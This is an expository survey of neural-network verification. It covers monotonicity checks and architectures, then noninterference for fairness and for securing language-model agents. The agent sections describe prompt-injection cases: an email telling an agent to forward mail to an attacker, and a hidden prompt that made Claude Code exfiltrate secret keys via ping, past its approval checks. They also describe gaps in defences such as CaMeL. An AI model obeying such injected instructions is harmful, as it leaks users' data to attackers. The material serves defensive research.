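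In a classifier with one output per class, every output can be monotone even though the decision is not. Suppose x is income, the output for "approve" is x + 0.3 and the output for "refuse" is 2x. Both outputs rise with income, but the classifier approves incomes up to 0.3 and refuses higher ones. The decision is monotone if the "approve" output minus the "refuse" output never falls as income rises. Wurm's definition requires each output to be monotone separately, which doesn't guarantee a monotone decision.

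### Checking slopes with one copy

Monotonicity compares two runs, but it can be checked with one copy of a piecewise linear network. In each linear region, the score has a constant slope with respect to income. If no region has a negative slope, the score never falls as income rises, because the change in score between two incomes is the sum of slope times distance over the regions between them. If a region has a negative slope, any two applicants in it who differ only in income form a violating pair.

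The loan network has three regions in each group:

| Group | Incomes | h1 | h2 | Slope of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0 to 0.5 | off | off | 0 |
| s = 0 | 0.5 to 0.9 | on | off | 1 |
| s = 0 | 0.9 to 1 | on | on | −1 |
| s = 1 | 0 to 0.5 | off | off | 0 |
| s = 1 | 0.5 to 0.7 | on | off | 1 |
| s = 1 | 0.7 to 1 | on | on | −1 |

The slope of −1 shows that the network isn't monotone in either group. A fourth pattern, with h2 on and h1 off, would have a slope of −2, but no applicant produces it. Checking monotonicity therefore requires determining which patterns are possible.

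Liu and colleagues do this with MILP, where each ReLU's binary variable z is 1 if the neuron is on. For the loan network, the solver minimises the slope z1 − 2·z2. With s = 0, the minimum is −1. Allowing fractional values of z would give a lower bound of −1.2 with less computation. A nonnegative lower bound proves monotonicity, so the solver doesn't always have to find the exact minimum.

The method is sound but can raise false alarms where several neurons switch at the same point. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) equals ReLU(x), which is monotone. The MILP constraints allow a neuron whose input is exactly zero to count as either on or off, so at x = 0 the solver can count the first neuron as off and the second as on, and report a slope of −1 that no region has.

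A faster check uses only the signs of the weights. If the product of the weights along every path from income to the score is non-negative, the network is monotone. The check also rejects many monotone networks. If the loan network's weight on h2 were −0.5 instead of −2, the slope above 0.9 would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the network would be monotone, but the check would reject it because the path through h2 would still be negative. In one network that Liu and colleagues certified as monotone, 42,972 of 100,000 paths were negative.

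The slope check is consistent with the proof in the first section that monotonicity isn't a trace property. That proof showed that no single set of permitted runs can define monotonicity for every network. Slopes depend on the weights of the particular network, which its runs don't record. Once the weights are fixed, a verifier can split the income range and check each piece separately.

Compared with the two-copy check, the slope check has half as many ReLUs and therefore far fewer possible activation patterns, although both problems are co-NP-complete. But the two-copy check can answer some questions that slopes can't:

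- **How far does the score fall?** A slope of −1 over a distance of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, while a slope of −100 over a distance of 0.0001 lowers it by only 0.01.
- **Does any decision change?** With s = 0, the loan network fails the slope check even though a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal.
- **Does the fall affect inputs that can occur?** A risk score might dip between two and three prior convictions and recover before three. The slope check would reject this network, but nobody has 2.5 convictions.

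### Training until the check passes

Liu and colleagues use the slope check to train monotone networks without restricting their weights. The method repeats two steps:

1. Train the network with a penalty on negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random points of the input domain in each update.
2. Run the slope check. If it fails, multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again.

Penalising only negative slopes always left the minimum slightly below zero, so they added a small margin. (The formula printed in the paper has the margin on the wrong side and would tolerate slightly negative slopes.)

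With 100 neurons in the first layer, the check took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer. Exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 binary variables. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues therefore split the network into pairs of layers and check that each pair is monotone. Passing this test guarantees that the whole network is monotone, but some monotone networks fail it, such as one whose first pair reverses the order of its inputs and whose second pair reverses it back. They avoid this problem by training every pair to be monotone.

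On COMPAS, the certified network was 68.8 percent accurate, compared with 67.9 percent for a deep lattice network (described below) with about a third more parameters. On a dataset of loan defaults, the difference was 0.1 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the certified network reached 66.3 percent and the lattice network 65.4 percent, but Liu and colleagues had also retrained the part of the certified network that reads the image. When they kept that part fixed, as they did for the lattice network, accuracy fell to 62.3 percent.

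### Correcting the score at prediction time

In the same year, Sivaraman and colleagues published another method, COMET, which can turn any ReLU network into a monotone predictor without changing its weights. The predictor replaces an applicant's score with the highest score the network would give anyone with the same or a lower income and otherwise identical inputs. This upper envelope of the network is monotone because a higher income only adds people to the comparison, which can't lower the maximum. The lower envelope is the lowest score the network would give anyone with the same or a higher income and otherwise identical inputs.

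The two envelopes can lead to very different decisions. With s = 0, both envelopes of the loan network approve everyone with an income of at least 0.65, as the original network does. With s = 1, the upper envelope rises to 0.2 at an income of 0.7 and stays there, so it also approves everyone with an income of at least 0.65. But the lower envelope is −0.1 at every income, because the original network's score at an income of 1 is −0.1, so it refuses everyone in the group. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

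If the function should be monotone in several inputs, the search has to vary them all together. Sivaraman and colleagues show that searching along each input separately and taking the largest result may not give a monotone function.

For each prediction, the predictor uses a solver to find the highest score with one applicant's data fixed, so it never builds the whole envelope. On a dataset of cars and their fuel consumption, this added a few seconds, while finding the worst violating pair for one feature took 48.29 minutes. This delay may be acceptable for a loan application but not for a fast controller, and it grows with the size of the network.

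The correction changes many predictions. Up to half of the examples in the car dataset had a counterexample, and up to 98 percent did in other datasets. Accuracy still hardly changed. For example, the mean squared error on the car data was 9.33 for the original network and between 9.19 and 9.63 with an envelope.

COMET can also train on counterexamples. It finds the worst counterexamples for each training example, labels them to be consistent with that example, and retrains the network. This reduced the number of counterexamples in the test data by 62 percent on average but didn't remove them all, so a guarantee still requires the envelope. With both methods, the error on the car data fell to 8.81 when three features had to be monotone. On Boston house prices, where the price should fall as crime rises, the error fell from 14.37 to 11.07. These errors are averages over three splits, with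 standard deviations of about 2 to 3. Requiring monotonicity can improve predictions by ruling out some fits to noise.

### Why non-negative weights are not enough

Both methods depend on a solver. The oldest alternative, which *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) traces to 1993, restricts the network's weights and needs no solver. If every weight is non-negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can't lower any neuron's value. Training can enforce this by using |w| in place of each weight w. If raising an input should lower the score, its first-layer weights are −|w| instead, and if an input has no required direction, its first-layer weights are unrestricted. All later weights are still non-negative.

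With ReLU, this construction can represent only convex functions. A function g is convex if its graph never lies above the straight line between two of its points. Formally, for any inputs u and v and any t between 0 and 1:

g(t·u + (1 − t)·v) ≤ t·g(u) + (1 − t)·g(v)

The proof goes through the network layer by layer:

1. The first layer's weighted sums are linear apart from a constant, so they satisfy the condition with equality, whatever the signs of the weights.
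2. Suppose a neuron's input z is convex. Since ReLU never falls, ReLU(z) at the intermediate point is at most ReLU(t·z(u) + (1 − t)·z(v)). Since ReLU is itself convex, this is at most t·ReLU(z(u)) + (1 − t)·ReLU(z(v)). The neuron's output is therefore convex too.
3. The next layer multiplies these outputs by non-negative weights and adds them up. This preserves the inequality, so the next layer's inputs are convex and step 2 applies again.

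The last layer's output is therefore convex. The first step holds for weights of any sign, so the output is convex even in the inputs in which it need not be monotone.

Convexity rules out diminishing returns. Suppose the lender wants to repair the score for s = 0 by keeping it at 0.4 for all incomes above 0.9, as the upper envelope does. A convex function that is 0 at an income of 0.5 and 0.4 at 0.9 has a slope of at least 1 by 0.9. Its slope can't decrease, so the function is at least 0.5 at an income of 1. No ReLU network with non-negative weights can therefore represent the capped score, however large the network is. Runje and Shankaranarayana demonstrate the problem by fitting x³, which is monotone but not convex below zero. Increasing the number of neurons from 2 to 32 barely improved the fit.

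Bounded activations such as the sigmoid avoid the problem but are harder to train, because their slope is almost zero over most of their range. Networks that use them also have bounded outputs, so they can't continue a rising trend beyond the training data.

### Architectures that can represent any monotone function

An architecture is a universal approximator of monotone functions if it can come as close as desired to any continuous monotone function on a bounded domain. Several architectures can do this, and all of them can represent the capped score exactly.

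**Min-max networks**, introduced in 1997, take the maximum within each group of linear functions with non-negative weights, then the minimum over the groups. The capped score can be written this way as min(max(0, x − 0.5), 0.4). These networks are hard to train, partly because only one linear function determines the output at each input, so each training example updates only that function. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (Tan, 2026), a smooth version from 2024 fixed the training problem.

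**Lattices** are lookup tables with interpolation. For the capped score, the table could list scores of 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.4 at incomes of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The function is monotone if no entry is lower than the one before it, which is a simple linear constraint. Deep lattice networks combine many such tables. Runje and Shankaranarayana called this the most widely used method in practice at the time of their paper, but it needs many parameters, since a table with only two grid points per input has 2^d entries for d inputs.

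**Mixed activations** are Runje and Shankaranarayana's own solution. They keep the weights non-negative but divide the neurons of each layer among three activation functions:

- ReLU itself, which is convex;
- its point reflection −ReLU(−z), or min(0, z), which is concave;
- a bounded function that clips z to the range from −1 to 1.

The capped score needs only the first two: 0.4 + min(0, ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.4).

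Their universality proof relies on the bounded function, and the number of layers it needs grows with the number of inputs. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that neither is necessary. Four layers are enough for any number of inputs if the activations alternate between functions that flatten out on the left, like ReLU, and functions that flatten out on the right, like its reflection. Given any finite set of examples whose targets are consistent with monotonicity, the proof builds a network that matches them all:

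1. For each pair of examples with different targets, a neuron in the first hidden layer separates the higher example from the lower one.
2. The second layer combines these neurons to describe, for each example, a region that contains it but no example with a higher target.
3. The third layer uses these regions to mark the examples whose target is at least a given value.
4. The output layer adds up the steps from each target to the next.

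With 1,000 examples, the first layer could need about 500,000 neurons, so the proof shows what is possible but isn't a practical design.

A corollary in the same paper is that ReLU networks with only non-positive weights are also universal if they have four layers, although those with only non-negative weights aren't. Two negative weights in a row preserve the order of the inputs but reflect the ReLU between them. For example, 0.4 − ReLU(0.9 − x), which has two negative weights, rises until x = 0.9 and then stays at 0.4, so it is monotone but not convex.

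Sartor and colleagues found that sign constraints make training sensitive to the starting weights. Their architecture therefore lets every weight have either sign and chooses the activation based on that sign. A positive weight w contributes w·ReLU(x), and a negative one contributes w·ReLU(−x). Neither term decreases as x increases, so the layer is monotone for any weights.

**Bounding the slope** is another approach. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) limits how fast the network's output can change, then adds a linear term steep enough to cancel any possible fall. The loan score never falls by more than income rises, so f + x is monotone, with slopes of 1, 2 and 0 for s = 0. The slope limit also makes the network more robust to small input changes.

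### How accurate are they?

The table shows the results that Sartor and colleagues collected for five datasets, except the one on blog posts. The first three columns give accuracy, and the last gives mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Method | COMPAS | Loan defaults | Heart disease | Fuel consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 13.34 |
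| Train and certify (Liu and colleagues) | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 |
| Mixed activations (Runje and Shankaranarayana) | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 8.37 |
| Bounded slopes (Nolte and colleagues) | 69.3% | 65.4% | 90% | 7.58 |
| Activation chosen by sign (Sartor and colleagues) | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 |

The newest method has the best result in every column, but on COMPAS and loan defaults all the methods, including the old one with non-negative weights and sigmoids, are within 2 percentage points of one another. The old method beats the certified networks on COMPAS. Liu and colleagues had measured only 67.3 percent for networks with non-negative weights, so their comparison may have understated how well this simple method can work.

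Results from 2026 suggest that accuracy on these datasets has almost stopped improving. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tests networks that learn a separate function for each connection, and users can plot and inspect these functions. The networks' accuracy is 69.6 percent on COMPAS, 65.5 percent on loan defaults and 89.6 percent on heart disease. Their error on fuel consumption is 6.7, but its standard deviation is 4.2.

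### Bounds from two corners

Monotonicity also makes verification easier. If a network is monotone in every input, its lowest output over a box is at the corner where every input is lowest, and its highest output is at the opposite corner. For the capped score, two runs are enough to establish that incomes from 0.6 to 0.8 give scores from exactly 0.1 to 0.3. If the network is monotone in only some inputs, a verifier can fix those at their extremes and search over the rest.

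This settles local claims quickly, but it doesn't settle global robustness, because a monotone network can be arbitrarily steep.

Most useful functions aren't monotone in every input, but many are the difference of two monotone functions. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses a network that computes p − q, where p and q are monotone networks with sign-constrained weights. Over a box of inputs with lowest corner a and highest corner b, the output lies between p(a) − q(b) and p(b) − q(a).

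The loan network already has this form, with p = h1 and q = 2·h2. For s = 0 and incomes from 0.85 to 0.95, p lies between 0.35 and 0.45 and q between 0 and 0.1, so the score lies between 0.25 and 0.45. Its true range is 0.35 to 0.4. We can tighten the bounds without changing the score by letting p be the capped score and q be ReLU(x − 0.9). Then p lies between 0.35 and 0.4 and q between 0 and 0.05, so the score lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

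No choice of p and q gives a smaller gap than this. Fingerhut and colleagues prove that the gap between the bounds is never smaller than the total variation, which for one input is the sum of all rises and falls. Here the score rises by 0.05 and falls by 0.05, so the total variation is 0.1. Some choice of monotone functions always reaches this limit, but it may be hard to find.

One way to look for a good choice during training is to add the gap between the bounds to the training objective, which takes only two extra evaluations per example. On a model of connected water tanks, a small penalty on the gap reduced it from 1.88 to 1.00 times the range found by sampling, while R², a measure of fit whose maximum is 1, fell only from 0.9999 to 0.9998. A penalty 100 times larger reduced R² to 0.86.

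The table compares methods on eight-layer networks trained to fit a function of one variable. CROWN and α-CROWN are standard methods that put linear bounds on each neuron, and α-CROWN also optimises those bounds for each problem. Times are comparable only between methods that use the same software.

| Software | Method | Gap relative to sampled range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | two corners | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
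| auto_LiRPA | interval propagation | 1.05 | 2.35 ms |
| auto_LiRPA | CROWN | 1.26 | 53.8 ms |
| auto_LiRPA | α-CROWN | 1.00 | 4,330 ms |
| CORA | two corners | 1.05 | 0.02 ms |
| CORA | zonotopes | 1.44 | 0.69 ms |

The corner method was about 20,600 times faster than α-CROWN, and its gap was 5 percent larger. Interval propagation, which tracks the range of each neuron, gives the same bounds, because in a network with non-negative weights these ranges follow the two corners. The bounds are thus tight because of the architecture and the training. Evaluating only the corners makes them about ten times faster to compute than interval propagation does.

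The method works less well for shallow networks. In another test, the gap for two-layer networks was 5.9 times the sampled range, compared with 1.08 times for zonotopes on ordinary networks. The architecture lowered R² by at most 0.011 across the main accuracy tests. These tests cover only small regression problems, so its effect on the accuracy of classifiers or image networks is unknown.

### Certifying large monotone systems

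The same idea helps prove that a physical system stays safe if the system itself is monotone, meaning that a higher state now, with a higher input, never leads to a lower state later. Many models of road traffic have this property, since more cars on one road don't lead to fewer cars on the next.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) uses neural networks to find barrier certificates for such systems. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is below a threshold for all starting states and above it for all unsafe states. Once its value is below the threshold, no step of the system can raise it above the threshold, so a system with such a certificate never becomes unsafe.

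Suppose half of a queue clears every minute and new arrivals fill up to 0.4 of the road. If the queue now fills a fraction x of the road, in a minute it will fill x/2 + u, where u is at most 0.4. The queue starts at 0.8 or less, and 0.95 is unsafe. The queue's length can serve as the certificate, with a threshold of 0.8. One simulation from the worst case, x = 0.8 and u = 0.4, gives a next length of 0.8. Because the system is monotone, every shorter queue with fewer arrivals stays at or below 0.8 too, so this one simulation proves that the queue never reaches 0.95.

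In larger systems, the certificate is a monotone network and the state space is divided into cells. In the simplest version, if the certificate is above the threshold at a cell's lowest corner, it is above it throughout the cell, so the cell needs no check. Otherwise, one simulation from the highest corner with the largest disturbance covers every state in the cell.

Alavi and colleagues prove that the search can be restricted to monotone certificates, because if any certificate exists, a monotone one does too, provided that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. Under some assumptions about how the state space is divided, the number of simulations grows linearly with the number of state variables. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, while competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory.

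The proof assumes that the system is monotone, and users have to justify that assumption from what they know about the system. The proof covers only the simulated system, so any differences between the simulator and the real system remain a risk. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, which could extend the method to systems that aren't naturally monotone.

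### Credit scoring

Credit scoring is one of the main applications of monotone models. For the loan-default dataset above, Liu and colleagues require the predicted risk to rise with past bankruptcies and debt-to-income ratio, and to fall with credit score, income and length of employment.

Sources disagree on whether the law requires monotonicity. Wurm writes that regulation imposes it in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but doesn't cite a rule. Tan, writing specifically about credit risk, describes strict monotonicity in every input as a choice that goes beyond what regulators demand. The US guidance that Tan cites, from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, calls for models to be conceptually sound and explainable, and monotonicity is a standard way to meet that expectation. At least for US banks, it is therefore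 better described as industry practice than as a legal requirement. Lenders usually apply it to the features of a scorecard, not to every raw input.

Many lenders can already get this guarantee without neural networks. A typical system summarises a customer's payment and borrowing history in a few numbers, such as an average over recent months or a count of missed limits, and passes them to an ensemble of decision trees with monotonicity constraints. If both steps are monotone, so is the whole system. Tan therefore argues that a monotone network should be compared with the monotone system lenders already have, rather than with an unconstrained network.

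Tan made this comparison on synthetic data, using a recurrent network that keeps a weighted average of past values and the highest value so far. Tan measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. When the hand-chosen summaries gave older months the wrong weight, the network's AUC was up to 0.019 higher, but it was never more than 0.004 above that of the strongest conventional system in that test. The network also did not learn some useful summaries, such as the longest run of months above a limit, so Tan added them by hand.

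## Noninterference: secret inputs, untrusted inputs and language-model agents

Noninterference requires that certain inputs have no effect on the output. It is stricter than monotonicity, which only restricts how the output may respond to an input. More recently, researchers have used noninterference, an idea from computer security, to protect language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model read documents and use tools, such as email, on a user's behalf.

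### From shared computers to networks

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982 for computers shared by people with different security clearances. In their model, commands change the computer's state, and each user sees certain outputs. According to SRI, where the theory was developed, one group doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does can influence what the second group later sees. Deleting all of the first group's commands from the history would leave the second group's outputs unchanged. Purdue University's lecture *Noninterference* points out that the 1982 paper separates the model of the system from the policy it must satisfy. The same machine can therefore satisfy one policy and violate another.

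A feed-forward network has no history, so only the input-output form remains:

for all x, s and s′: f(x, s) = f(x, s′)

In the loan network, s affects the score only through h2. The difference between the two groups' scores, f(x, 0) − f(x, 1), depends on income as follows:

- For incomes up to 0.7, it is 0, because h2 is off in both groups.
- For incomes from 0.7 to 0.9, it is 2x − 1.4, which rises from 0 to 0.4.
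- For incomes above 0.9, it stays at 0.4.

The network therefore satisfies noninterference for incomes up to 0.7 and violates it for all higher ones. This threshold depends on what the observer sees. Someone who knows an applicant's income can infer s from the exact score at any income above 0.7, but from the decision alone only above 0.75.

### Secrets, untrusted data and protected attributes

So far, s has been a secret and the score has been public. Suppose instead that applicants enter s themselves and the lender can't check it. Now s is untrusted, and the lender wants a decision it can trust. An applicant with an income of 0.8 and s = 1 can get the loan by entering s = 0. The same formula rules this out, and the same pair violates it.

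Security researchers call the first requirement confidentiality and the second integrity. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) orders the labels for each so that public data may flow into secret data and trusted data may flow into untrusted data, but not the reverse. The two kinds of label are independent. A bank balance is usually secret and trusted, while a web page is public and untrusted, so a system that handles both kinds of data needs to track both labels.

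Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, treat a protected attribute s as the secret. Since attribute-flip fairness is noninterference for the decision, tools built to find leaks can check for discrimination. They also prove that noninterference guarantees statistical parity, meaning equal approval rates, if s is statistically independent of the other inputs. Equal approval rates do not guarantee noninterference, however. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and a lender approves applicants with s = 0 only if their income is below 0.5 and applicants with s = 1 only if it is 0.5 or higher. Both groups have an approval rate of 50 percent, but changing s would reverse every decision.

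One of Teuber and Beckert's case studies is the Java program that the German government publishes for calculating the wage tax that employers deduct. The program has about 1,500 lines and also calculates church tax, so each employee's religion is one of its inputs. It has 35 inputs, and 21 of them can be any integer, which rules out exhaustive testing. Teuber and Beckert used an automatic tool called Joana to prove that religion doesn't affect the wage tax in the versions from 2015 to 2023.

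Some programs' outputs have to depend on a secret. A password checker, for example, must reveal whether the password was right. Teuber and Beckert allow justified exceptions with a classification R that sorts inputs into categories. Changing the protected attribute may change the decision only if it also changes the category. For the loan network, R could put both groups in one category for incomes up to 0.75 and in separate categories above that. The network's decisions satisfy this weaker requirement. R specifies exactly where the lender treats the groups differently, so an auditor can ask for a justification, but meeting the requirement doesn't make the decisions fair.

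### Why trained networks fail the exact test

Programmers can write a tax program in which religion never affects the wage tax. Training rarely produces a network with this property. If we vary only the two weights that connect s to the loan score, 0.2 and −2, the score is independent of s only when at least one of them is exactly zero. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so it is unlikely to make either weight exactly zero. The correlations in the training data that Wurm points to make this even less likely.

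Suppose training had reduced the weight of 0.2 to 0.0001. The score would still differ between the groups by up to 0.0002, so the network would fail. No decision would change, because the difference appears only at incomes near 0.9 and above, where scores are far from the threshold of 0.15. But if s were also an input to h1 with the same weight, applicants with incomes between 0.6499 and 0.65 would get the loan only if s = 1. A verifier would correctly report this violation, although it would hardly matter to the lender.

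There are three main ways to deal with this.

The first is to remove the input. As with fairness, this gives an exact guarantee but leaves proxies in place. It also isn't possible when the program needs the input for something else, as the German tax program does.

The second is to allow a tolerance δ on the change in score, as in the section on complexity. The original loan network needs δ = 0.4, while the version with the tiny weight needs only 0.0002. A tolerance suits fairness and integrity, where the size of the effect matters, but it suits secrets less well, because even a difference of 0.0002 reveals s to anyone who knows the income and sees the exact score.

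The third is to measure how much the output reveals. One standard measure uses vulnerability, the probability that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. Suppose half of the applicants have s = 1, incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and the observer knows the income and sees the score. For 70 percent of incomes the score doesn't help and the guess is right half the time, while for the other 30 percent the guess is always right. The vulnerability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65, compared with 0.5 without the score. The leak is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these two values, log2(0.65/0.5), or about 0.38 bits.

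Tolerance and leakage can rank networks differently:

| Network | Largest change in score | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original loan network | 0.4 | 0.38 bits |
| Weight on s reduced to 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.14 bits |
| The same, with scores rounded to two decimals | 0.01 | 0.003 bits |
| A network that reads s for one income in 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.001 bits |

Rounding removes most of the leak because the two groups' scores now differ only when a rounding boundary falls between them. But those differences are 0.01, which is 50 times the largest difference before rounding. The last network leaks least on average, but its few affected applicants are treated as unequally as those of the original network.

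Computing leakage is harder than finding a violating pair. Wurm notes that computing leakage requires counting how many inputs lead to each output, and that researchers have used approximate counting for neural networks.

#### From leakage to fairness

Teuber and Beckert show that vulnerability needs an adjustment before it can measure fairness. Suppose 98 percent of applicants belong to one group, and a lender approves a random 97 percent of that group and refuses everyone else. An observer's best guess of an applicant's group is always the larger one, even after a refusal, so seeing the decision doesn't improve the guess. The measured leak is zero, although nobody in the smaller group can get a loan.

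They therefore calculate vulnerability as if all groups were the same size. They then multiply it by the number of groups and subtract 1 to get a measure they call fairness spread. For the loan network's decisions, the vulnerability is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.625, so the spread is 2 × 0.625 − 1 = 0.25. This is the share of incomes at which the decision depends on the group.

The result can change if the protected attribute influences other inputs. Teuber and Beckert compare a rule that uses only a credit score with one that requires higher scores from people near retirement. Their spreads are 0 and 0.2, respectively. They then add a causal model, invented for the example, in which older people tend to live in areas that raise their credit scores. Under this model, the rule that uses age has the lower spread, because its stricter threshold partly cancels this advantage.

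### Why a language model can't provide the guarantee

For an agent, the untrusted inputs are the emails, files and web pages it reads, and the outputs that matter are its tool calls. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. If the agent obeys, the attack is a successful prompt injection, in which text meant as data acts as an instruction.

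Noninterference would rule this out by requiring the same tool calls whatever the emails contain. But a language model processes its instructions and data as one stream of text, and any part of that text can influence the next word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that the model should therefore be treated as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and that security should come from the software that surrounds the model and carries out its tool calls.

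Training a model to resist injections makes attacks less likely to succeed, but it doesn't guarantee that they will fail. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a monitor correctly refuses forbidden requests 99 percent of the time, attackers can still search for and exploit the 1 percent it misses.

Both papers describe an attack on the coding agent Claude Code. A prompt hidden in a code file instructed the agent to read secret keys and send them to an attacker's server using the network command "ping". The agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running ping. The attack violated integrity, because untrusted text determined the agent's action, and confidentiality, because secret data reached an outsider.

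### Labels and checks before tool calls

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and updates them as the program runs. With the simplest labels, anything computed from a secret is secret, and anything computed from untrusted data is untrusted. A more detailed secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cy may read one document and Ben, Cy and Di may read another, only Ben and Cy may read a text that combines them. A more detailed integrity label lists everyone who could have influenced the data, so combining two documents merges their lists.

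Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used for a particular reply. The safe choice is to give each reply the combined label of everything the model has read. Before a tool call, the surrounding program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules:

1. An action with consequences, such as sending a message or a payment, may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
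2. Data may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

In the email example, the first rule blocks the attack because the model chose the recipient after reading untrusted email. With only the second rule, the agent could still obey the injected instruction, but it could send data only to people already allowed to read it.

However, the first rule also blocks the summary the user asked for. Once the model has read an untrusted email, everything it writes is untrusted, and it can't take any action with consequences. A common solution is Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern from 2023. One model plans the task and requests tool calls but never sees untrusted data. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't use tools. In the example, the quarantined model writes the summary and the program stores it in a variable. The planner then refers to that variable in a tool call, and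 the program sends its contents to the manager, so the planner never reads the summary. The untrusted emails can still change the summary's content but not its recipient, so the policy has to allow untrusted text in the message body.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. Before the planner sees any untrusted data, it turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Policies, also written in Python, use these records to allow or deny each tool call. An injection can change a value, such as an account number, but can't rewrite the program.

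No theorem shows that CaMeL's tracking catches every forbidden flow. One obstacle is the choice of Python, whose dynamic types, exceptions and reflection (a program's ability to inspect and change itself) make strong guarantees difficult, as *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes.

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, hides a tool result from the planner only if reading it would make the planner's context more secret or less trusted. The quarantined model can answer in restricted formats, such as yes or no, and the answer's label records the format. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer, because an attacker can influence it by at most one bit. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents everyday tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. With the policies enforced and OpenAI's o1 as the model, FIDES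 completed 16 percent more tasks than a basic planner.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It requires that the steps an agent took in one run have the same public effects when repeated on data that differ only in the secrets. It doesn't consider whether different secrets would have led the agent to take different steps. For example, an agent could send an outsider the fixed message "please call me" only when a bank balance exceeds $10,000. The message contains no secret, so explicit secrecy holds, but its arrival reveals something about the balance.

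Costa and colleagues chose this property because, they argue, full noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from calling any tool with public effects after calling one that may read secrets.

### The branch not taken

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's tracking can miss flows that depend on which branch of a program runs. CaMeL does handle the simplest case, in which a program sends an email only when a secret balance is high. The condition is secret, so CaMeL blocks the email.

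Changing a variable is harder to track. Suppose a public variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" if the secret balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when this change happens, because the change depends on a secret condition. If the balance is high, nothing changes, so the variable is still "yes" and still labeled public. The program can then send an email if the variable is "yes", and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

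In the run with the high balance, the program never writes anything secret to the variable. The leak shows up only when this run is compared with the other one, where the variable would have been "no". Because noninterference is not a trace property, a monitor can't detect the leak from one run alone.

One remedy is to analyse every branch before the program runs. Another is to stop a run as soon as code inside a branch that depends on a secret tries to change something public. In the example, the run with the low balance would stop at the change, while the other would continue and send the email. An observer can still learn one bit from whether the run finishes. Most information-flow systems allow this leak because preventing it would rule out many useful programs.

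This leak is more serious because CaMeL retries failed plans in an ordinary Python loop that its tracking doesn't cover. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time.

### What LLMbda proves

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value and the conversation with the model have labels. A program can copy the conversation for a side task or clear it, so programmers can build the dual-LLM pattern or choose another design. If the model replies with code, the code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it. LLMbda also stops a run when code whose execution depends on a secret condition tries to add to a public conversation.

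The main theorem, which Garby and colleagues call termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, applies to every program in the language, including agents that generate and run code. It is probabilistic because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt, so one must compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes. It is termination-insensitive because the secret may still affect whether a run finishes.

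More precisely, consider two starting points that differ only in data the observer can't see. Each gives a probability for every visible result, and any remaining probability belongs to runs that never finish or that a check stops. For example:

| | Result A | Result B | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second secret | 40% | 40% | 20% |

To compare them, we take the larger probability for each visible result and add these up, and the theorem guarantees that the total is at most 100 percent. Here it is 50 + 40 = 90 percent, so the theorem allows this difference. The two rows could have been identical if some of the unfinished runs had finished. Suppose instead that every run finished, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent for one secret and 50 and 50 percent for the other. The total would be 110 percent, which the theorem rules out. If a program always finishes,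 the probabilities must be the same for both secrets. In general, the difference between the two sets of probabilities can't exceed the average probability of getting no result.

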